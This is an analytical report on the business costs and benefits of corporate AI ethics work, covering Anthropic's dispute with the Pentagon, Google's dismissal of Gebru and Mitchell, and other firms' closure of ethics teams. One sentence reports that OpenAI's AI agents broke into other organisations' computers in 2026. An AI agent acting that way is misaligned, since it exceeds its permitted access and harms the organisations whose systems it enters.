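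Xiong and colleagues found a stronger link in low-technology industries than in high-technology industries. They suggest that technology companies have already built these practices into their research, so extra attention from executives adds less. The result is least encouraging for the companies that employ most AI ethics researchers. The sample also leaves out financial companies and companies without patents, and it ends in the year before ChatGPT appeared.

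In *Doing versus Saying*, Bughin (2024) studied large companies around the world and found that only a few used responsible AI methods extensively. Social pressure was associated more with designing policies, which Bughin calls "saying", than with implementing them, while competitive pressure was associated more with implementation. This counts against the view that ethics work is only a burden, because competition should eliminate a practice that only adds costs. Perhaps companies in competitive markets adopt the parts that improve products, such as testing and documentation, and leave the rest as written policy.

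Bughin also found that companies with better data, better AI systems and more skilled staff went further with responsible AI. That supports an explanation of the patent results that is less favourable to ethics work, which is that well-run companies are good at several things at once. If so, a company could copy a successful competitor's responsible AI programme and see no benefit, because the competitor's success came from its engineers.

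### Share prices

Investors' reactions might reveal the value of ethics work more quickly than patents do. An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing a company's share price with the price expected without the news. For a single day, the unexplained part of the change, or abnormal return, is

R − (α + β × M),

where R is the change in the company's share price, M is the change in the whole market, and α and β describe how the share usually moves in relation to the market. Researchers estimate α and β from a period before the event.

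On 8 February 2023, people noticed that an advertisement for Bard contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, while the American market fell about 1.1%. If α is about zero and β about 1.1, the expected change was −1.2%, which leaves an abnormal return of −6.5%. For a company of Alphabet's size, that was a loss of tens of billions of dollars.

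This loss can't be attributed to the AI error alone. Microsoft had demonstrated its new chatbot the day before, and investors found Google's presentation that morning disappointing. They may have cared much less about the telescope mistake than about whether Google was losing its position in search. An event study can't separate the effects of news that arrives together, and a single company's share price is noisy, so researchers normally average over many events.

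Many such studies cover data breaches, but far fewer cover AI failures or ethics announcements. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost about 2.1% of their market value, on average, within two days of announcing a security breach. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) found a clear loss only when outsiders had accessed confidential information. Investors' reactions to data breaches are a fair guide to how they treat a failure that exposes a company to lawsuits, but probably not to how they would treat a biased product that breaks no law.

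Falls in share prices may also be brief. Facebook's shares dropped 6.8% on the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica revelations in March 2018 and kept falling for more than a week, but they had regained their earlier level by 10 May. When news leaked in July 2019 that the company would pay a record fine of about $5 billion over its handling of users' data, its shares rose. Investors had expected a fine and apparently cared more about ending the uncertainty than about the money.

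A clumsy attempt at fairness can also hurt a company's share price. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot, which the company had tuned to show a range of people, drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google suspended the feature, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% two trading days later, while the market barely moved. Anyone who had asked for historical pictures before the launch could have found the fault, so the case supports more testing at least as well as it supports the view, for which it is sometimes cited, that ethics work is a waste of money.

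### Fines and settlements

Legal costs are easier to measure than reputation because courts and regulators publish them.

| Company | Year | Allegation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2019 | Misled users about control of their data | $5 billion |
| Facebook | 2021 | Collected face data in Illinois without consent | $650 million |
| Meta | 2024 | Collected face data in Texas without consent | $1.4 billion |
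| SafeRent | 2024 | Scored Black and Hispanic tenants unfairly | About $2.3 million |
| iTutorGroup | 2023 | Software rejected older job applicants | $365,000 |

The large sums all concern privacy. Illinois law sets damages for each violation, so the total grows quickly when a company has millions of users, and Texas law allows similar penalties. Far fewer people had claims in the discrimination cases. SafeRent and iTutorGroup are also much smaller than Meta, so their payments would have been lower in any case. Still, a company that looked only at past settlements would spend its ethics budget on privacy and very little on fairness.

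*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Meta may make a much bigger payment, of up to $17 billion over ten years, under a deal proposed in August 2026 to settle claims by 51 attorneys general. The attorneys general alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children and teenagers use them compulsively. The deal does not require Meta to admit wrongdoing. The case is about the design of the whole product, and AI that selects posts is only one part of that. But ethics staff would raise this sort of harm, and a team judged on monthly users would have reason to ignore it.

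Even rare settlements of this size could justify an ethics group. Suppose a group costs $8 million a year and its only benefit is to make a $1.4 billion settlement less likely. It pays for itself if it reduces the chance of one by

8 / 1,400 = 0.6 percentage points a year.

If ethics work cut a company's annual risk of an expensive scandal from 2% to 1.4%, researchers would need data on thousands of companies for a year, or on hundreds for decades, to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. The lack of strong evidence that ethics work prevents such scandals is therefore about what we would expect whether or not it does, and it means that companies cannot prove the benefit to a finance director who asks.

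### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic had a public dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It is the best-documented recent case of a company facing consequences for an ethical refusal, because the parties had to submit evidence to a court.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to remove its restrictions on military use and accept a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei told officials that Claude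 could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also mentioned that he might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI took Anthropic's place in a deal worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*.

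### Lost contracts and new users

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth at most $100 million a year over two years, roughly 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Particle News reported was about $14 billion in February. Annualised revenue is an estimate of a year's revenue based on a recent shorter period.

The wider ban threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies began removing or suspending Claude within days. A partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars",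 at least 20 times the most it could have earned from the contract in a year. It had a reason to estimate high, since it was asking a judge to stop the ban, but the government did not dispute that contractors had started looking for alternatives.

Anthropic sounded calmer in public, where Amodei wrote in a company statement that the formal designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Customers could apparently read the same letter and disagree about how safe it was to keep buying.

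Among ordinary users, Anthropic's reputation improved. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app research company Sensor Tower. American downloads of the Claude app doubled in two days, rising 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day. In-app subscription revenue rose by about 60% over the same two days, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. ChatGPT uninstalls almost quadrupled on 28 February, the day OpenAI's deal became widely known, and one-star reviews of the app increased nearly ninefold.

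These were real decisions, and some of the new users paid, so in that respect they are better evidence than stated choices in an experiment. However, Claude had already climbed about 100 places in the store's ranking in the month before the dispute came to a head, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. News coverage also made millions of people aware of the app, which does not mean they approved of its maker. ChatGPT's daily users in America fell only about 2% from the week before, and its worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

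When Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares, it was reporting annualised revenue of $47 billion. Investors had just valued it at $965 billion (also reported in GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*). The dispute clearly didn't cripple the company. But it would be a mistake to credit the refusal with the growth, because demand for AI was rising quickly everywhere and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which had more reason than app users to be nervous. A court had also suspended the ban on 26 March, so nobody knows how much revenue the full ban would have cost.

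Anthropic did lose government business. In June, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). It planned to finish the move by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

### Two courts disagree

On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had misused a law aimed at sabotage. She noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his deputies was still emailing Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

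On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate case under a different law, passed in 2018. It held by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Meanwhile, lawyers were advising military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's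 *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

The disagreement matters to any company considering a similar refusal. In Lin's view, the government punished Anthropic for arguing in public, and might quietly have made a deal with it afterwards. If Lin is right, a company could reduce the risk by refusing in private, but it would give up the goodwill that brought Anthropic so many new users. If the Washington ruling stands, a supplier that turns down a government's terms may have to consider losing other customers as well as the contract.

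In the prospectus it published in October, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or decide against them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told them that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list nearly everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are poor evidence of how likely the harm is. But they do show that Anthropic's lawyers considered its ethical positions relevant to its value.

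Most companies would find it harder to take the same position. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that a special share controlled by its founders would carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the sale. Shareholders who disliked an expensive refusal could not easily remove the people responsible.

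The decision also came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He negotiated with the department, wrote the public refusal and took the criticism for it, and the court's account of the facts describes no role for an ethics group. Research may have contributed indirectly, because Amodei's case against autonomous weapons relied on what Anthropic had learned from training and testing Claude. That is closer to a safety team's work than to research on fairness or privacy, and another chief executive could have signed the contract after reading the same test results.

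## What did the departures of Gebru and Mitchell cost Google?

Between December 2020 and February 2021, Google lost both leaders of its best-known ethics group, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The dispute damaged the company's standing among people who study AI ethics, as its own head of research admitted. It also gave other scientists a good reason to read Google's papers more sceptically. There is little sign that Google found it harder to hire AI researchers in general, though the figures needed to check this are not public.

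### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict words. Nobody from Gebru and Mitchell's group was invited, according to Simonite's WIRED report, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of such models. She hadn't, so the two wrote a paper with Mitchell, three more of Gebru's colleagues and one of Bender's students.

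*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models were becoming too big. BERT, a 2019 model that Google used in its search engine, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By early 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. The researchers worried first about the electricity needed to train such models. They pointed out that people in the Maldives may lose their country to rising seas, while companies build the largest models for English, not for the Maldivian language, Dhivehi.

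The researchers also argued that a bigger collection of web pages is not necessarily more varied, because young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet than others do. Companies were also collecting text faster than anyone could check or describe it, a problem the researchers called "documentation debt". They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start of a project and collecting only as much text as the team could document.

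They also argued that language models put words together without understanding them, as a parrot might, and that people tend to see meaning in fluent text anyway. A model could therefore mislead readers or repeat abuse from the online text it was trained on. As models have improved, the claim about understanding has become the most disputed in the paper.

Little in the draft of "Stochastic Parrots" was new. Kahn (2020) noted in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* that OpenAI had discussed bias and environmental harm in its GPT-3 paper, which won a prize at a leading AI conference the month Gebru left Google. An academic who read the draft told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

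### Google's objections

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, knew about the paper by October and told Gebru he would "definitely learn from reading it". But in late November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, ordered her to either withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave a list of the paper's supposed faults to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. By Gebru's account, the list included a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

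Dean later gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer reproduced in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before the conference's deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also thought the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

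Google employees disputed this in an open letter reported by VentureBeat (2020). They wrote that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper, that Bengio and a subject expert had approved it, and that the final version was not due for more than a month. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the paper may have broken the two-week rule and still had a manager's approval. But if the problem was missing references, there was time to add them.

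Dean was probably right that one number in the paper was far too high. At a staff meeting in February he complained of data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". The published paper cites an estimate that developing one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 57 average people produce in a year. In April 2021 Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, including Dean, put the true figure at about 3.2 tonnes. The mistake came from earlier research that many others had cited, and correcting it would have left most of the paper's argument intact. Reviewers for FAccT, the conference the team had submitted it to, accepted the paper.

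### A resignation or a firing?

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave once she had made sure her team could manage. The second went to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and their allies. She told them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held executives accountable for the results, and suggested seeking outside pressure instead.

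Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed. She added that parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Most people would call Gebru's departure a firing, though Google has always called it a resignation. She had written that she would leave if the company refused her terms, but she offered to go at a later date. Google made her departure immediate and gave her conduct as a reason.

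It is still unclear who wanted the paper withdrawn, or why. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. One employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival teams with closer ties to product managers thought her group was intruding on their work. Gebru had also been in several angry disputes at Google, including one over a colleague accused of sexual harassment, and some co-workers found her hard to deal with. If her relations with management were the main cause, the case is weaker evidence that Google suppresses inconvenient research. Reporters soon found better evidence of such suppression in Google's treatment of other papers.

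### The review of "sensitive topics"

In June 2020, months before the dispute, Google added a round of checks for papers on "sensitive topics", Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that December. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, face analysis and bias in Google's own services. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether "Stochastic Parrots" went through this process.

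They did find three papers that Google had asked researchers to soften. One was about recommendation software like YouTube's, and a manager told the paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft included concerns that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published version instead included the claim that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

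Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written another of the three, emailed hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" changes by company lawyers. His team had shown that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. According to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), the lawyers made the team replace "dangers" with "risks" and delete references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content. Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and had only corrected legal terms that the researchers had used inaccurately. That may explain why a word such as "breach" was removed, but it doesn't explain well why "concerns" was changed to "considerations".

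### Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a program to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. Times Higher Education's *Google whacked* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that Mitchell had copied "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's treatment. Both statements could be true. The paper came out in March with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" listed as an author, and Mitchell said that Google had ordered her name removed.

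On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google also announced the results of its inquiry into Gebru's exit. Dean apologised for how he had handled it, and the company said it would grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff, Bloomberg reported. Google had just put Marian Croak, a Black vice-president known for her work on internet telephony, in charge of all its responsible AI teams. Grant and Bass (2021) described the appointment as an attempt to steady those teams "after months of chaos". Google also promised clearer rules for reviewing papers.

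### Who protested

The largest protest was an open letter demanding that Google explain its decision and commit to academic freedom. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that more than 1,400 people had signed by the morning of 4 December. By 9 December the letter had more than 5,300 signatures, over 2,200 of them from Google employees. On 15 December MIT Technology Review (2020) counted more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 others. The totals had barely changed by late March, even though Google had dismissed Mitchell in the meantime. Because each person could sign only once, the steady totals don't show that people had stopped caring.

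Far fewer people resigned. David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at Google, left over Gebru's treatment. Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, left over her treatment and the dismissal of April Christina Curley, a Black recruiter. Baker worked on user safety and neither man was well known for AI research, although AI News (2021) wrote that "high-profile AI experts" had left. Bengio, who had worked on AI at Google for 14 years, was a more serious loss. He left for Apple in spring 2021. His farewell message did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, though he had publicly supported Gebru in December and Croak's appointment had reduced his responsibilities.

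Outside the company, some computer scientists announced they would no longer review Google's papers for conferences. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a report by CNN, describes several other refusals. Two academics withdrew from an invitation-only Google workshop on robotics, including Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell University, who called the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell "a real fiasco". Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas, who studies data storage and had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would not accept any more money from the company.

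Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google in March. He had applied in late November, days before Gebru left, because he thought Google was building a potentially "industry-leading ethical AI team". His case is unusually direct evidence that an ethics group can improve a company's reputation with academics, and that the company can lose that benefit quickly.

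FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in early March, just before the meeting at which Bender presented the paper. Google had sponsored every earlier meeting. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, told VentureBeat that Google's money "would not be in the best interests of the community". Gebru had helped found the conference and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs, so the organisers had personal reasons to be angry. Ekstrand said, however, that Gebru took no part in the decision. The suspension did not cover DeepMind, another sponsor owned by Google's parent company.

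Three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), ended their sponsorship agreements with Google on 10 May. They said the company had set "a dangerous precedent" for what research and advocacy the field would permit. Two had received $20,000 and $15,000 from Google, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021), and none had turned away a sponsor before.

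### How large was the reaction?

Compared with the size of Google, most of these numbers are tiny.

| Reaction | Number | Google's total, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who signed the letter | Nearly 2,700 | About 135,000 employees at the end of 2020 |
| Employees who publicly resigned over Gebru by early February 2021 | At least 2 | The same 135,000 |
| Academics who refused a research grant | 1 | More than 6,500 grants in 15 years |
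| Conferences that suspended sponsorship | 1 | Numerous conferences sponsored each year |
| Other groups that ended sponsorship | 3 | Not known |

About 2% of employees signed the letter. That figure understates the anger among researchers, because most of Google's 135,000 employees worked in sales, operations or other parts of engineering. The 2018 letter against the Project Maven military contract is a better comparison. More than 3,000 employees signed it, roughly 3.5% of the workforce then. The two protests were similar in size, but in 2018 the staff got what they wanted. Ending a small contract was much easier for Google than reinstating a critic of the technology it planned to build into its search engine.

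Stark's refusal was the first that Google could recall among more than 6,500 grants. It saved the company $60,000 but lost it a working relationship with a scholar in the field. Such losses are hard to count because academics who never apply for a grant don't appear in any total. Chidambaram's decision became public only because he talked to a journalist. Stark said his department had enough money, but many academics couldn't afford to turn down a grant. An earlier study comparing the technology and tobacco industries had found that nearly 60% of researchers at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies.

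The bigger AI conferences did not follow FAccT. The International Conference on Machine Learning, which had listed Google as a $20,000 sponsor in 2020, said it was still open to Google's sponsorship in 2021. There was also no sign that many reviewers were refusing to read Google's papers. The conferences would have struggled to cope with such a refusal, because Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organization.

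Customers and investors hardly reacted, and Alphabet's revenue rose 41% in 2021, to $258 billion. But nine Democrats in Congress wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI. Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help show that Google could police itself. Suppressing it gave critics an example of Google failing to do so, and drew far more attention to an unremarkable survey of the literature, which has since been cited thousands of times.

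### Trust in Google's research

Scientists had good reason to trust Google's papers less. Reuters had described specific edits to them, citing internal documents for some, and Google did not deny changing Carlini's paper. At the staff meeting in February, an employee asked Dean about outside researchers who planned to read the company's work "with more skepticism". Dean answered that Google would regain their trust by continuing to publish good papers, including on responsible AI.

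In the reported cases, the edits changed a paper's wording, its mentions of products and the findings it included. Nobody accused Google of inventing results. Readers could therefore still believe the numbers in a Google paper, but if the paper didn't mention a fault in a Google product, they could no longer assume there wasn't one.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) compares this with medicine, where trials paid for by drug companies tend to favour the sponsor's product even when the methods are sound. One reason is that companies choose what to publish. Medical journals now expect authors to disclose who paid them. In April 2021, some founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics asked companies for similar disclosures, including the names of those who had vetted a paper.

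Much of this distrust came from the review process rather than the departures themselves. Google began its checks on sensitive topics in June 2020 and might have kept them quiet for years if the dispute had not encouraged staff to talk to reporters.

It is much less clear whether researchers' behaviour changed. If they had stopped trusting Google, they might have cited its ethics papers less often than similar papers from Microsoft, but no one seems to have published this comparison. There is also no published count of Google's papers at FAccT before and after 2021. Google was one of the largest contributors to the main ethics conferences, so a complete withdrawal would probably have lowered industry's share of their papers, which stayed roughly flat through 2022. Growth at other companies could easily have offset a modest fall in Google's papers.

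### Standing among ethics researchers

The evidence of damage is strongest in this case, partly because Google admitted it. Croak told staff in February 2021 that repairing the harm to Google's brand would take time. In May, Dean told the technology site CNET that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Executives usually have reason to play down such damage, so their admissions carry some weight.

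FAccT is also small enough for a few hundred unhappy people to matter. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found only 186 full papers in the conference's proceedings from 2018 to 2021. The study also included an anonymous survey, answered by 60 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers, and several complained about corporate influence. One warned against giving key positions at the conference to researchers from large technology companies. That criticism applied to the whole industry, which suggests that Google's competitors also lost some trust because of what Google did.

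Google lost Gebru and Mitchell's work as well as their goodwill. Their group of about a dozen people had invented model cards and persuaded the Gmail team to stop suggesting gendered pronouns in automatic replies, after finding that the feature assumed an engineer was a man. The group had also helped convince Google to limit a face recognition service to identifying public figures and offer it only to media customers it had vetted, which left other business to Microsoft and Amazon.

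Google could replace the researchers more easily than it could replace their independence. Two weeks after Gebru's exit, the remaining members of her team wrote to Pichai that their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests", Fortune (2020) reported. He did not meet their main demand, that Google offer Gebru her job back at a higher level. Alex Hanna, the sociologist who had sent the letter, and Dylan Baker, an engineer, left in February 2022 to join the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded with money from charitable foundations. Gebru told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2022), that she had expected large technology companies to blacklist her.

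Google meanwhile expanded its responsible AI staff. Croak took over about 100 engineers in ten teams, and in May 2021 she said the company would double that number. Google had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the year before Gebru left, so it never depended on a single group for this research. In 2024 it moved its responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people who build its models. The move may give them more influence over products, but it probably leaves less room for the kind of paper Gebru wanted to publish. It is unclear how much of the original group's work continues there in 2026.

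### Hiring AI researchers

Most AI researchers don't work on ethics, and there is little evidence that the dispute put them off Google. Kress-Gazit and Chidambaram show that some of the anger spread to robotics and data storage. One machine-learning researcher at Google told Simonite that the news had felt like a punch to the gut, but did not mention leaving. Carlini, who had compared the company's lawyers to Big Brother, stayed until 2025. Alphabet's workforce grew from about 135,000 to 156,500 during 2021 and to 190,000 in 2022. These totals include every kind of job, so they would not reveal a shortage of a few dozen good AI scientists.

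The effect on Black researchers was probably larger. In 2020 Black women made up 1.6% of Google's American workforce, and they were leaving at a rising rate. A contributor to the Tech Workers Coalition newsletter (2022) wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. She had brought other Black researchers into the field through Black in AI, whose members include many of the people Google said it wanted to hire. When Black in AI ended its sponsorship agreement with Google, the company lost a good way to meet them, but nobody has published figures on how many of them refused to apply.

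To measure the effect on hiring, one would need to know what share of Google's job offers AI researchers accepted before and after December 2020, and the same for a similar company that had no such dispute. If G₁ and G₂ are Google's acceptance rates before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the other company's, the estimated effect is

(G₂ − G₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

Suppose Google's rate fell from 60% to 54% while the other company's fell from 60% to 55%. Then the dispute accounts for one of the six percentage points Google lost, and the other five had some other cause, such as start-ups offering more money. Anyone who looked only at Google would wrongly blame the dispute for the whole drop.

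A suitable company to compare with Google would be hard to find. Facebook had its own scandal in autumn 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal documents about harm to its users. Microsoft is a better choice, but candidates who turned Google down because of Gebru's departure might have gone there instead, which would raise Microsoft's acceptance rate and make the effect on Google look bigger than it was. Google could at least use its own acceptance rates to check whether ethics researchers became harder to recruit than other AI scientists, but it has not published those rates.

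## What followed when other companies cut ethics and safety teams?

Google dismissed the two leaders of its ethics group but kept most of its ethics staff and hired more. Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI closed whole teams between 2022 and 2026, usually saying briefly that the work would continue elsewhere. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta faced little beyond critical news stories. OpenAI's reputation suffered more, mainly because respected researchers resigned and said why, and because its AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

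| Date | Team | Stated reason | Where the work went | Documented reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Meta would pursue the same goals through other teams | Other Meta teams, with no guarantee of a job | Press coverage |
| November 2022 | Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Company losses of over $4 million a day | No known successor | Criticism from former staff and academics |
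| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | General layoffs, with product teams taking more responsibility | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI | Critical coverage based on leaked recordings |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | To bring staff closer to product development | Mostly the generative AI group | Press coverage |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | To integrate safety more deeply into research | Other research teams | Resignations, an open letter, questions from Congress |
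| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Little explanation; its leader was resigning | Other teams | Press coverage |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Routine reorganisation | Other teams | Press coverage |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness (OpenAI denies closing it) | "Streamlining", according to the *Financial Times* | Separate leaders for each type of risk | Press coverage |

The Twitter, Microsoft and Meta teams were ethics groups. OpenAI's were mostly safety teams, although AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment also dealt with AI's effects on society. OpenAI's record is therefore weaker evidence about how companies value research on fairness or privacy.

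### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and about a week later dismissed roughly half of its 7,500 employees, including almost the whole ethics group and its head, Rumman Chowdhury. Besides studying photo previews, the group had helped show that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries, and had run a contest that paid outsiders to find bias. Musk said he had no choice when the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

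If Twitter had picked names at random for cuts on that scale, a team of ten would have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of losing everybody, so Musk evidently removed the ethics team as a unit. He did the same to the human rights and accessibility teams, presumably because he thought Twitter could run without any of them.

Twitter's advertising revenue then fell by about half, according to Musk. Advertisers complained mostly about hate speech and accounts impersonating their brands, so the loss of the ethics group can explain little of the drop. Regulators took more interest in other departures. When Twitter's heads of privacy and security resigned that November, the Federal Trade Commission said it was following events at the company "with deep concern". Twitter was already under a legal order about protecting users' data but had no equivalent order about fairness.

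Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. Its job was to show product designers how the company's responsible AI rules applied to what they were building. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting, in which John Montgomery, a vice-president, said executives were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, but he refused and said the team was not going away but "evolving". Five months later, Microsoft dismissed the remaining members.

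Microsoft dismissed all seven members of its ethics team while cutting 10,000 jobs, or about 5% of its workforce. A team of seven would normally lose nobody in a cut that size, so the general layoffs do not explain the dismissals. However, Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which set the rules, and said it had spent six years adding people to this work across its product teams. Two months after the last dismissals, it reported that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time.

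The team's last known dispute with a product group concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Members warned in a memo that it could harm artists' livelihoods by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft had adopted none of the team's proposals before releasing the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the concerns. Both accounts may be true, because Microsoft could have addressed the concerns in another way.

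Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team two months before its first mass layoffs. About two dozen engineers, ethicists and other specialists on the team advised product teams on possible harms. A former director said the team had persuaded the designers of Facebook's dating service not to let users filter people by race. Meta said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it did not guarantee them jobs.

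A year later Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team, and most of its members joined the group building generative AI products. The team had lost staff by then, and *Business Insider* had described it as "a shell". The same report said the team's projects had to go through long negotiations before being carried out. Its members may have gained influence by joining the product group, but Meta has not published anything that lets outsiders check.

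### OpenAI's first three closures

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, which *Lawfare* described as an expensive commitment because computing is the company's main cost. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed (*Fortune*, 2024). *Fortune* later reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised 20%.

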